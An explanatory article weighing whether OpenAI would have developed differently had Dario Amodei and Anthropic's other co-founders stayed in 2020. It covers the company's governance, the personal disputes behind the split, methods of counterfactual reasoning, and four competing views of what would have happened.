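# Would OpenAI have developed differently if Anthropic's founders had stayed?

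## OpenAI in 2020, the people who left, and how such a question can be answered

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. In December 2020 its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, resigned along with his sister Daniela Amodei, policy director Jack Clark and other senior staff, after disputes over safety and over who held power in the company. In 2021 they started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI later launched ChatGPT, fired and rehired its chief executive Sam Altman, lost several leading safety researchers and changed its legal form. Whether any of this would have gone differently had the group stayed is a separate question from whether founding Anthropic was good for the world.

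### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. In 2018 it took in $49.9 million in contributions, spent $51.5 million, and ended the year with net assets of about $2.2 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Musk, its main financial backer until then, resigned from the board in February of that year.

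The leadership had meanwhile concluded that the most capable systems would need far more computing power, and therefore billions of dollars. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the first round, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns.

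That charter, a statement of principles from 2018, commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under its merge-and-assist clause, if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it.

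On paper, then, the nonprofit's directors had the last word in 2020. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) reports eight voting directors, with no members or shareholders who could appoint them and no outside party whose approval they needed. Three ran the company: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis. The return counts only four directors as independent; the fifth outsider was probably Zilis, whom the nonprofit paid $200,000 that year. (The 2019 announcement, as it now reads online, already lists Zilis, but the filing for 2019 has Sue Yoon instead, and Zilis testified to joining in 2020, as Local News Matters (2026) reported.)

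Nobody in the departing group sat on OpenAI's board. Their closest tie to it was Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, who had one of its eight votes.

OpenAI's commercial side was still small when the group left, two years before ChatGPT. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI had said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". Little more than a year later it had a product, an interface (the API) that let outside developers build its language model GPT-3 into their own applications. Developers needed approval to use it, and OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live.

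### Who left and who stayed

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to *Anthropic*, an organisation chart of the company (Palazzolo, 2026). Their jobs covered much more than safety.

| Co-founder | Position at OpenAI | What they ran or worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Set research direction jointly with Sutskever; led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3; had earlier led the safety team |
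| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Oversaw the safety and policy teams; had earlier co-led the language-model project |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Ran the policy team |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability | Led research into what happens inside neural networks |
| Tom Brown | Research engineer | Led the engineering of GPT-3 |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher | Built the team studying scaling laws, the regular way models improve with more data and computing power |
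| Jared Kaplan | Consultant | Worked with McCandlish on scaling laws |

The group that left held OpenAI's senior safety and policy posts, but it also included the people who had led GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the researchers whose scaling work gave OpenAI its reason to build larger models. The common description of the split as a walkout by safety staff is therefore incomplete. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. When announcing the departure, OpenAI (2020) credited Dario Amodei with work on both models and with co-leading research. Any estimate of what OpenAI lost has to count both caution and technical speed, and losing them could have affected its development in opposite ways.

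OpenAI said in its statement that "a handful" of colleagues were leaving with him. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima reprinted, put the number at nearly a dozen besides the two Amodeis. Those who went to Anthropic over these months included Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez from policy, Tom Henighan from the safety team, and the engineers Benjamin Mann and Nicholas Joseph.

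Most of OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend, did not follow Anthropic's founders. The team was called Reflection and had seven members at the end of 2020, none of whom moved directly to Anthropic. Its leader, Paul Christiano, left to work independently. Jeffrey Wu, Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe were among those who stayed. Jan Leike arrived in early 2021 to lead alignment research, and Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo later joined a group in the policy team that studied the future of AI. So OpenAI still had people doing safety research in 2021, but it no longer had a head of research who had come up through the safety team, or a vice president whose whole job was safety and policy. Mira Murati, who had led the API's launch, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Altman described safety as a key part of that role, which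 made the same executive responsible for safety and for the products it might delay.

### Timeline

- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes its charter.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and begins a staged release, publishing smaller versions first while watching for misuse.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI creates the capped-profit company.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion in it.
- **November 2019:** Altman writes to the board about Dario Amodei's promotion to vice president of research.
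- **May–June 2020:** OpenAI introduces GPT-3 and then the API, its first commercial product.
- **29 December 2020:** OpenAI announces that Amodei and colleagues are leaving.
- **Early 2021:** The group starts Anthropic; Leike joins OpenAI.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic issues its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger models to safety measures.
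- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns within days under a new board with Bret Taylor as chair.
- **May 2024:** Sutskever leaves OpenAI, as Fortune (2024) reported, and so does Leike.
- **May 2025:** OpenAI (2025) drops a plan to end nonprofit control, and says its for-profit arm will become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside shareholders' interests.
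- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes the change on terms that, as set out in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, let the nonprofit appoint and remove the new company's directors.
- **May 2026:** Altman and former directors testify in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) covered.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Inter Capital.
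- **November 2026:** Anthropic goes public, making its founders far richer, as described in The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026).

### Testing a claim about what would have happened

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if one past event had gone differently. Nobody can rerun 2021 with Amodei still in his old job, but historians face the same difficulty whenever they call something a cause. Saying that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War implies a claim about what would have happened in 1914 if he had lived. Fearon (1991) observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that political scientists with only a few cases to study reason this way all the time, though the method's standing was unclear.

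The standard complaint about counterfactuals is that people imagine whatever past suits them. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, calls the results "counterfactuals of convenience". That is a risk here because Anthropic's founders have an interest in believing that they could have achieved little by staying, and critics of the split in believing the opposite.

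In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals. The cause and effect should be clear. The assumptions connecting them should be consistent with each other and with the imagined change. The change should disturb as few established facts as possible. The assumptions should also agree with well-supported theory, agree with known statistical patterns, and have implications that can be checked against other real events. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, thought many existing criteria were too strict for history. The statistical criterion can't be applied to OpenAI, because there are no statistics comparing laboratories whose research chiefs resigned with those whose chiefs stayed. The criteria that can help in OpenAI's case are a small change, consistent assumptions,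 and implications that can be checked against other events.

It matters how even a small change to history comes about. Levy notes that the odds of war in 1914 would have depended on whether the assassin missed, hit only the archduke's wife, or never made an attempt. Similarly, "the group stays" covers at least four scenarios. In *staying on existing terms*, the group keeps the titles and powers it had in 2020. In *staying with a veto*, OpenAI lets the group's safety team block product releases. In a *delayed departure*, the group remains in 2021 but leaves or is pushed out within a few years. In a *change of chief executive*, the conflict ends with Altman's removal.

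Some of these changes are larger than others. Levy argues that the closer people came to making another choice, the less history has to be rewritten, and that an option they rejected because its drawbacks looked too great is a poor starting point. According to the Journal's account, which rests on interviews with people at both companies, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, so some version of staying was a real possibility. A veto is a larger change because OpenAI's leaders would also have had to give up power they wanted to keep.

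Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, is less troubled by this sort of problem. The example is whether Virmajoki would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If the oatmeal was missing because nobody had been shopping, there might have been no bread either, but one can simply imagine the oatmeal gone and everything else unchanged. This works less well for people who had reasons to leave, because whatever persuaded them to stay, such as a concession from Altman, would itself have changed OpenAI.

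A counterfactual has to be consistent. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have managed nearly as well without railroads, partly because cars would have come sooner. Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars early could have built railroads too. It would be a similar mistake to imagine that the group stayed at OpenAI but Anthropic still existed as a competitor. If the group stays, there is no Claude, no Responsible Scaling Policy, and no Anthropic for unhappy OpenAI researchers to join. Karnofsky, whose name disappears from the list of directors after 2021, might have kept his seat on the board. The counterfactual also has to include the group's engineering as well as its caution. An OpenAI with Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish might have had stronger models earlier, and so more to sell.

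Lebow uses the end of the Cold War to illustrate the use of outside evidence. To judge how much Mikhail Gorbachev mattered, a researcher can study the other men who might have led the Soviet Union in 1985 and infer their policies from their records and the pressures they would have faced. Such research may show that the person mattered little. Levy cites a study by Frank Harvey, which concludes that Al Gore would probably also have invaded Iraq if he had been president.

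There are a few such records for OpenAI, including what the company did while the group was still there and what happened to Leike, Sutskever and others who stayed and pressed for safety, although none of them held Amodei's combination of posts. Anthropic's behaviour shows how the same people acted once in charge, but they were running a younger company that had to catch up with OpenAI, so it is imperfect evidence of how they would have acted as OpenAI's executives.

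Levy also warns that later events can push history back onto its old course. The United States escalated the war in Vietnam after a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965, and some historians treat the attack as an important cause. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed. He said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another incident would have come along to prompt the escalation. Similarly, if the two sides at OpenAI had settled their quarrel in December 2020, it could have broken out again in 2021 over the next product, so a delayed departure needs to be considered separately.

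Such claims also become less certain the further ahead they reach. If a prediction depends on four steps and each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all four happen is about 24 per cent. A claim about OpenAI's legal structure in 2025 depends on many more steps than the one or two needed for a claim about how it would have run its API in 2021, so it deserves less confidence even when each step seems likely.

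## Why the group left and what would have kept it

Keeping the group at OpenAI would have required addressing its reasons for leaving, which its members have described more harshly over time. In an interview in March 2022, Dario Amodei said the founders had been trying at OpenAI to make a "focused bet" on "scaling plus safety", and Daniela Amodei said they had wanted to pursue that research together. These remarks, which Matuschak copied out in *Anthropic AI*, contain no complaint about Altman. Four years later, in a message to Anthropic's staff that Fortune (2026) reported, Dario Amodei called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". In June 2026 he said that distrust of Altman had been decisive.

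Journalists have supplied most of the detail. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), discusses what OpenAI's staff called "The Divorce". Hagey and Jin's Wall Street Journal article, which To Vima reprinted, appeared in March 2026. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz followed in April with a long New Yorker article about Altman's trustworthiness, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *OpenAI #16*. In September The Atlantic published an article by Kevin Roose, drawn from the research for the book *The AGI Chronicles*. Long Yue's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and QbitAI's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarise Roose's article at length in Chinese.

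### The conflicts of 2016 to 2020

The disagreements began before Amodei worked at OpenAI. In early 2016 he shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and Karnofsky. Brockman, who knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe, often visited. He once argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, the people building it should tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest forecasts, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman later saw the conversation as an example of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

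Amodei joined OpenAI in the middle of that year. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list each employee's contributions, and 10 to 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. He also considered quitting over a plan to seek money from rival governments.

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Soon afterwards, Brockman mentioned in a meeting that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman hadn't told Amodei that he had given them this power. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, since being able to fire the boss is different from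 running the company, but the second gave power over Altman to the two men Amodei had wanted out of charge.

Farrow and Marantz describe the second promise as a secret deal in which Altman got the title of chief executive and agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, all three men confirm that there was a pact. Altman disputes that it was a trade for the job, and Brockman says it was informal and that Altman volunteered it.

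Brockman and the Amodeis then fought over the language-model project. Alec Radford, the researcher who had laid the groundwork for the GPT models, was leading it with Daniela Amodei, and Brockman wanted to join. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Altman lobbied for Brockman, and Daniela offered to step down rather than have him on the project. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. This mortified Radford, who felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. Hagey and Jin report no safety argument on either side, but the dispute decided who would control the work that led to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

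Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

Amodei's promotion to vice president of research in 2019 dealt with some of these grievances. Altman told the board by email that November that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that in return Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The arrangement lasted a few months.

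The relationship broke down when Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he remembered the conversation somewhat differently and had accused the pair only of "political behavior".

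By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman's long review of Daniela Amodei accused her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman, who saw it beforehand, called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. The dispute may have been partly about safety, because a safety team's approvals and checks are also bureaucratic processes. QbitAI mentions repeated clashes over safety between her and other executives, including Brockman and Murati.

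Other colleagues also complained about the group. The Amodeis and their allies had private Slack channels and used safety jargon that outsiders couldn't follow. A former colleague told Roose that Dario Amodei would declare that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, which made "because of safety" a quick way to win any argument. Long Yue writes that this infuriated people on other teams.

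### What Amodei asked for

Amodei thought about leaving for at least a year before he did. In 2019 he told colleagues by email that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary, because commercial pressure could override it. He considered moving to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Kaplan suggested that he start a company with the people who cared most about safety, and by the end of 2020 he had six co-founders.

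Before resigning, Amodei gave Altman conditions for staying. According to Roose, the most important was that the safety team be able to veto new product releases. Long Yue writes that Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped the demand would force a compromise. OpenAI refused. Hagey and Jin report that when Altman visited Amodei's house, Amodei also said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

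These accounts are compatible, since Amodei could have raised different demands at different moments. Each condition would have cost OpenAI's leaders something different:

- **The veto** would have taken the final decision on releases away from the chief executive. At the time that meant mainly the API, but it would have covered everything that came later.
- **Reporting to the board** would have reversed the terms of November 2019, under which Amodei answered to Altman. OpenAI would have had a head of research whom its chief executive could not overrule or dismiss alone.
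- **Not working with Brockman** would have meant moving a co-founder away from research, or out of the company. Brockman was also one of the eight directors, so unless he left the board, Amodei would still have been reporting partly to him.

In 2018 Amodei stayed because of a promise from Altman, and in 2019 he accepted another set of assurances. By the end of 2020 he wanted formal powers that would hold even if Altman changed his mind, and the conditions all reflect that. A friendlier conversation or a better title would probably not have been enough.

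In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei also wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies, among which he counted OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. The memo helps show how far apart the two sides were, because Amodei wasn't asking for a laboratory that sold nothing. But he wrote it shortly before starting his own company, so it may be a better guide to what he hoped to build than to what he would have accepted at OpenAI.

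### The negotiated exit

While the talks went on, the seven future founders were preparing to leave. They set up a secret Slack channel named BATNA, a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". There they discussed which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many chips they would need, QbitAI reports. When it became clear that Altman would not meet the conditions, they hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations over their departure.

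Under the resulting agreement, the group got a few weeks to recruit OpenAI employees and in return promised not to poach any more for a year. It could also take some internal research documents. Both sides promised not to disparage each other publicly, which may help explain why the Amodeis sounded so mild in 2022.

The recruiting terms suggest what OpenAI was willing to accept to avoid granting a veto. It let the group leave with colleagues and research material, and secured a year's protection against further recruitment. The terms also make it harder to draw conclusions from who stayed, because some employees who were still at OpenAI in 2021 might have gone to Anthropic if it had been free to recruit them.

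At a company-wide video meeting in December 2020, Altman opened with research news and handed over to Amodei, who announced that he and six others were leaving to start an organisation focused on safety. Employees filled the chat with shocked reactions and wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. Clark typed "I love you all", and then the seven screens went black because OpenAI had removed them from the call. It had also cut off their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. A few hours later the seven held their first meeting as a new company, Long Yue recounts, without computers, chips or a settled name.

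### How far to trust the accounts

All this reporting relies heavily on people with a stake in the story. OpenAI and Anthropic had become bitter competitors by 2026, and both were preparing to go public. Anthropic benefits if customers and recruits believe its founders left on principle, while OpenAI benefits if they believe the founders wanted power.

There is nevertheless a lot of evidence. Hagey and Jin had sources at both companies, and Roose spoke to more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat messages. Farrow and Marantz had documents connected with Amodei, including private notes he kept for years on how Altman and Brockman behaved. Notes made at the time are better evidence than five-year-old memories, but Amodei was recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him, so he was probably less likely to note when Altman kept his word.

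The New Yorker's version of the plotting accusation comes largely from these notes. Hagey and Jin tell nearly the same story, but that may not be independent confirmation, because only four people were directly involved and two of them were the Amodeis. The 2018 pact is much better supported, because all three parties confirm that it existed. The terms of Amodei's promotion come from an email Altman wrote.

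Accounts of the dispute over Microsoft's investment and the merge-and-assist clause differ more. In the New Yorker version, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers, Altman denied that it existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. In Long Yue's summary of Roose's article, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the protection Amodei wanted, and Amodei concluded that this was a lie. In QbitAI's summary of the same article, Altman said he would deal with the matter and then left it out of the contract. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute. The accounts could describe different stages of one long argument, but they don't establish exactly what Altman said.

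OpenAI also rejects the most damaging description of its plan to raise money from governments. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration and had never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman says he was not serious about the idea. But Amodei objected at the time, in a December 2017 email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives.

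Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Altman, judged the New Yorker article mostly fair but thought it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and that some of its material could have been cut. Farrow and Marantz found no single incident that settled whether Altman was honest, and their case rests on an accumulation of smaller ones. These are enough to show that Amodei had stopped trusting Altman, and why, even for readers who doubt Amodei's version of particular conversations.

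### Principle or rivalry

Hao traces the break to a real disagreement about danger. Because Amodei took seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a threat to humanity, where others might have seen ordinary executive behaviour. Hao adds that Anthropic later used the contrast to help its reputation. The Decoder, discussing Hagey's reporting, finds plenty of support for the safety explanation but also personal slights, power struggles and a constant feeling of being overlooked, especially between Amodei and Brockman. People at OpenAI have privately called the Amodeis power-hungry virtue signallers.

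Distrust explains more of the group's conduct than ambition or release policy does. Someone who believes his chief executive will say anything to get agreement has reason to ask for a veto and a direct line to the board, and to regard further promises as worthless. If Amodei had mainly wanted rank and recognition, the settlement of November 2019 should have satisfied him, because it gave him both. He left a year later anyway, for a company he then imagined as a laboratory of about 50 people. Concern about release policy alone would not easily explain why he refused to work with Brockman or fought to keep him off the language project.

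OpenAI's managers could reasonably reply that a veto held by Amodei's own team would also have made him the most powerful person in the company. The demand would have looked the same whether he wanted the veto for safety or for himself, and he may not have separated the two motives. QbitAI reports that management suspected him of using safety to take over decisions, and that he suspected management was ready to drop any safety measure that got in the way of business.

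Sutskever's later change of mind about Altman is evidence against a purely personal explanation. He was one of the two men Amodei had not wanted in charge in 2018, and he and Amodei were never close. Yet by 2023 he too had concluded that Altman's conduct was incompatible with building AGI safely, which Amodei's quarrel with Brockman can hardly explain. Distrust of Altman on safety was probably the main cause of the split, and the rivalry with Brockman made a settlement much harder to reach. OpenAI therefore could not have solved the problem just by adopting a better safety policy, because Amodei would still have doubted that Altman would follow it.

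### How much history each scenario must change

*Staying on existing terms* requires no change in OpenAI's structure, but it is hard to imagine because Amodei had already tried those terms and rejected them. By December 2020 he had co-founders and a plan, so he would have needed a reason to put up with conditions he found intolerable. The scenario is easier to imagine if history changes earlier, for instance if Altman never makes the accusation of plotting, or if Kaplan never suggests starting a company. It is mainly useful as a baseline for what the group's presence might have done without any new powers.

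A *delayed departure* would have required fewer changes to what happened. Altman wanted Amodei to stay, Amodei hoped for a compromise, and they had settled their differences twice before. Altman had also once agreed to keep Brockman off a project. If he had kept Brockman away from Amodei's teams and offered some right to delay a release while the safety team examined it, Amodei might have accepted for a time. The earlier settlements suggest that this one wouldn't have lasted, since the 2018 promise soon caused a new grievance and the 2019 promise failed within months. If the group had still been at OpenAI in January 2021, it would most likely have left within a few years, with the idea of a new company already worked out.

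*Staying with a veto* requires a much bigger concession, which OpenAI considered and refused. Altman could have changed his mind if he had thought that losing the group would be ruinous, but the exit terms suggest he thought OpenAI could survive it. The board could also have imposed a veto on him. It had eight directors, so a majority was five. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all voted against the veto, all five outsiders would have had to vote for it, and the board would then have overruled its chief executive on the central question of his job. A veto that the board could override would have been a smaller change and easier to agree on, but it would have protected less.

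The largest change would have been a new chief executive. Altman evidently thought this possible in 2020, because he accused the Amodeis of turning the board against him. But the obvious ways to remove him were blocked. Under the 2018 pact, only Brockman and Sutskever could ask him to resign, and Brockman opposed the Amodeis in the quarrel. A board vote would have needed the same five outsiders, including Karnofsky, whose family tie to the Amodeis would have made his vote look partisan. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's board approached Amodei in November 2023 about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, though the idea didn't get far. By then Sutskever had turned against Altman, and Amodei had spent almost three years running his own company. In 2020 Amodei had neither run a company of his own nor won over a majority of the directors, so this scenario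 needs several people to have acted quite differently.

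## Four views of what would have happened

If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed, OpenAI would have kept their work and would not have had Anthropic as a competitor. People disagree about what the group would have done inside the company. It might have slowed OpenAI down, lost every important argument, or helped OpenAI build stronger models sooner. A fourth view is that Anthropic's absence would have mattered more than anything the group did at OpenAI. Hardly anyone has argued these views in full as answers to this question, so some of the reasoning below is a reconstruction.

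### The group would have restrained OpenAI

Many OpenAI employees saw the departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach, and it is natural to think that the company lost its brakes that day. Nobody seems to have defended this view at length in print, so the argument is a reconstruction:

1. The group held the posts that set research direction and oversaw safety and policy.
2. OpenAI would have struggled to replace the people who had led GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it had a reason to listen to them.
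3. They had beaten Altman and Brockman before, for example when they kept Brockman off the language-model project.
4. They would have gone on using their influence to make OpenAI more careful.

If all four are true, OpenAI would have launched its products later than it did, or tested them more thoroughly first.

The argument doesn't require a formal veto, because a vice president can slow a launch by asking for more tests, keeping engineers on other work or complaining to the directors. A few such delays could have added up to a year. Leike and the other safety researchers who arrived in 2021 would also have had allies among the senior executives, including one who ran research and could give them staff and computing power.

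The group could also have kept threatening to resign at every launch, but it lost that leverage when it resigned in December 2020. Altman would not grant a permanent veto to keep the group, but he might have made a smaller concession, such as three more months of testing, to avoid losing his head of research in the middle of a project.

Keeping Brockman off a project cost OpenAI no revenue, so that victory is weak evidence of what would have happened when a product was at stake. "Careful" also has to be defined modestly, because Amodei has said that he took part in commercialising GPT-3, and his ideal company was to be one-quarter "market". The view is most plausible as a claim about when and how OpenAI would have sold its models, and much less plausible as a claim that the group would have stopped it from selling them.

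### The group would have lost the arguments, or its jobs

The opposite prediction is that OpenAI would have done roughly what it did anyway, after more quarrelling. It rests on these premises:

1. Altman made the final decisions about money and releases, whatever titles other people held.
2. Investors wanted products, and OpenAI would have depended on investors more each year.
3. The employees who joined to build those products would have wanted to launch them, and would have gained from the company's growth.
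4. Executives who keep objecting without the power to decide eventually give in, lose their posts or leave.

Amodei is the best-known person to hold something close to this view. He explained his resignation in a November 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He called it "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision" and said that people who think they have a better one should leave with colleagues they trust and build it. He thought that if the new company does well, others will copy it, and that this changes their behaviour far more effectively than arguing with them "if they're your boss".

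He also said the split was over how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly, and over whether safety was more than something a company says "because it helps with recruiting". He denied that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or opposed commercialisation, though he said there had been much discussion of how to do the deal.

His later explanations were more personal. On the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he said that he had led the GPT-3 project but that people at the top had made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, The Decoder reported. He said that working for someone whose motives are not sincere is "not going to work" and means contributing to "something bad". In June 2026 he again cited distrust and a different vision, but told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that he was at peace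 with each company going its own way (Business Today, 2026).

Hao's *Empire of AI* gives a more concrete version of the complaint. Several members of the group told individual directors that Altman had made the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 foregone conclusions, and had let people who objected believe they had a say until it was too late. If that is accurate, senior posts at OpenAI carried much less influence than they appeared to, and the group's titles are poor evidence that it could have restrained the company.

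Amodei blames the people in charge, whereas the numbered argument's premises about investors and employees would apply under almost any chief executive. A new chief executive could have made OpenAI much more cautious if Altman was the problem, but if the problem was the need for money, Amodei himself would have faced it in the same job. Hao leans towards the second explanation because she thinks Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style and hardly at all in substance.

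Daniela Amodei described the decision to leave more cheerfully in a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published: "We were running towards something versus running away from something." This is another reason to doubt that the group would have stayed for long. People who dislike their conditions may stay if those improve, but improvements at OpenAI would not have given the founders a company of their own.

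### The group would have made OpenAI faster

Both of these views treat the group as a source of caution. Its members were also some of OpenAI's best builders of large models, which supports a quite different prediction:

1. The group did much of the work that put OpenAI ahead in language models by 2020.
2. Its members wanted to build larger models quickly, and thought this would help safety.
3. With them, OpenAI would have progressed faster after 2020 than it did with the people who took over their work.
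4. Once OpenAI had a stronger model, the group could not have kept it off the market for long.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the large AI companies, made the fullest case for the first two premises in a 2025 essay. Ellen argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists", first inside OpenAI and then in competition with it. The essay is openly one-sided because Ellen thought Anthropic's staff had already made the case for their work and somebody should make the case against it. It covers what the founders did, but not what would have happened if they had stayed, so the premise about progress after 2020 is a reconstruction.

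Ellen's history begins with a safety project. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Brown, Leike and others published a method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two results is better. Amodei wanted to try it on a language model good enough to hold a conversation about human values. The existing model, GPT-1, was too weak, so he worked with Radford to build bigger ones.

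GPT-2 did well enough to convince Amodei that enlarging language models might be the fastest route to AGI. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 specialised chips, and researchers at the time considered a few dozen a lot. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once for GPT-3. Some colleagues argued that smaller steps would be more scientific and easier to predict. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed Amodei, for different reasons.

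Ellen thinks this work also helped OpenAI commercially. A larger version of GPT-2 persuaded Bill Gates, the last important sceptic at Microsoft, shortly before the company invested. Human feedback later made the models agreeable enough to sell. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders co-wrote the scaling laws paper, which showed every competitor that larger models would keep getting better.

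The group had reasons for hurrying, and Ellen's essay answers three of them.

- **Someone else would have done it anyway.** Ellen replies that nobody else was close to doing it. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them.
- **Building first would buy time for safety.** Amodei's plan was to get ahead and then hold the model back while researchers made it safe. Ellen objects that OpenAI published its methods, which helped others catch up, and soon sold access to GPT-3.
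- **Waiting would make later progress more sudden.** If chips keep improving while research stands still, whoever finally starts can make a very large jump, a problem known as hardware overhang. Ellen answers that buying huge numbers of chips leads manufacturers to make more and better ones, so that hurrying enlarges the supply it was supposed to use up.

Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and doubted that OpenAI would have done so without Amodei's circle. But Ellen also acknowledged that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and that Amodei had not intended GPT-3 to reach customers so soon and felt Altman had misled him. These points are consistent with the view that the group would have lost its arguments if it had stayed, since OpenAI used its models but ignored its advice about releasing them.

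Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the faster pace had done any harm. One accepted that GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought it better to have such models early, while computing power was limited and researchers had time to study them. This reader also thought it would be worse to leave the most advanced work to people who didn't care about the risks, even if doing so slowed progress a little. Ellen asked how the argument for having the models early accounted for the extra investment in chips that followed ChatGPT, and admitted not knowing how to model it.

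An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee didn't have time for a detailed answer and was relying partly on information that isn't public, so it is hard to tell which claims the employee disputed. Another reader objected to the word "accelerationists", which usually means people who want faster progress for its own sake. Ellen answered that the word described what the group had done, but agreed that its members had worried about safety and tried to delay releases.

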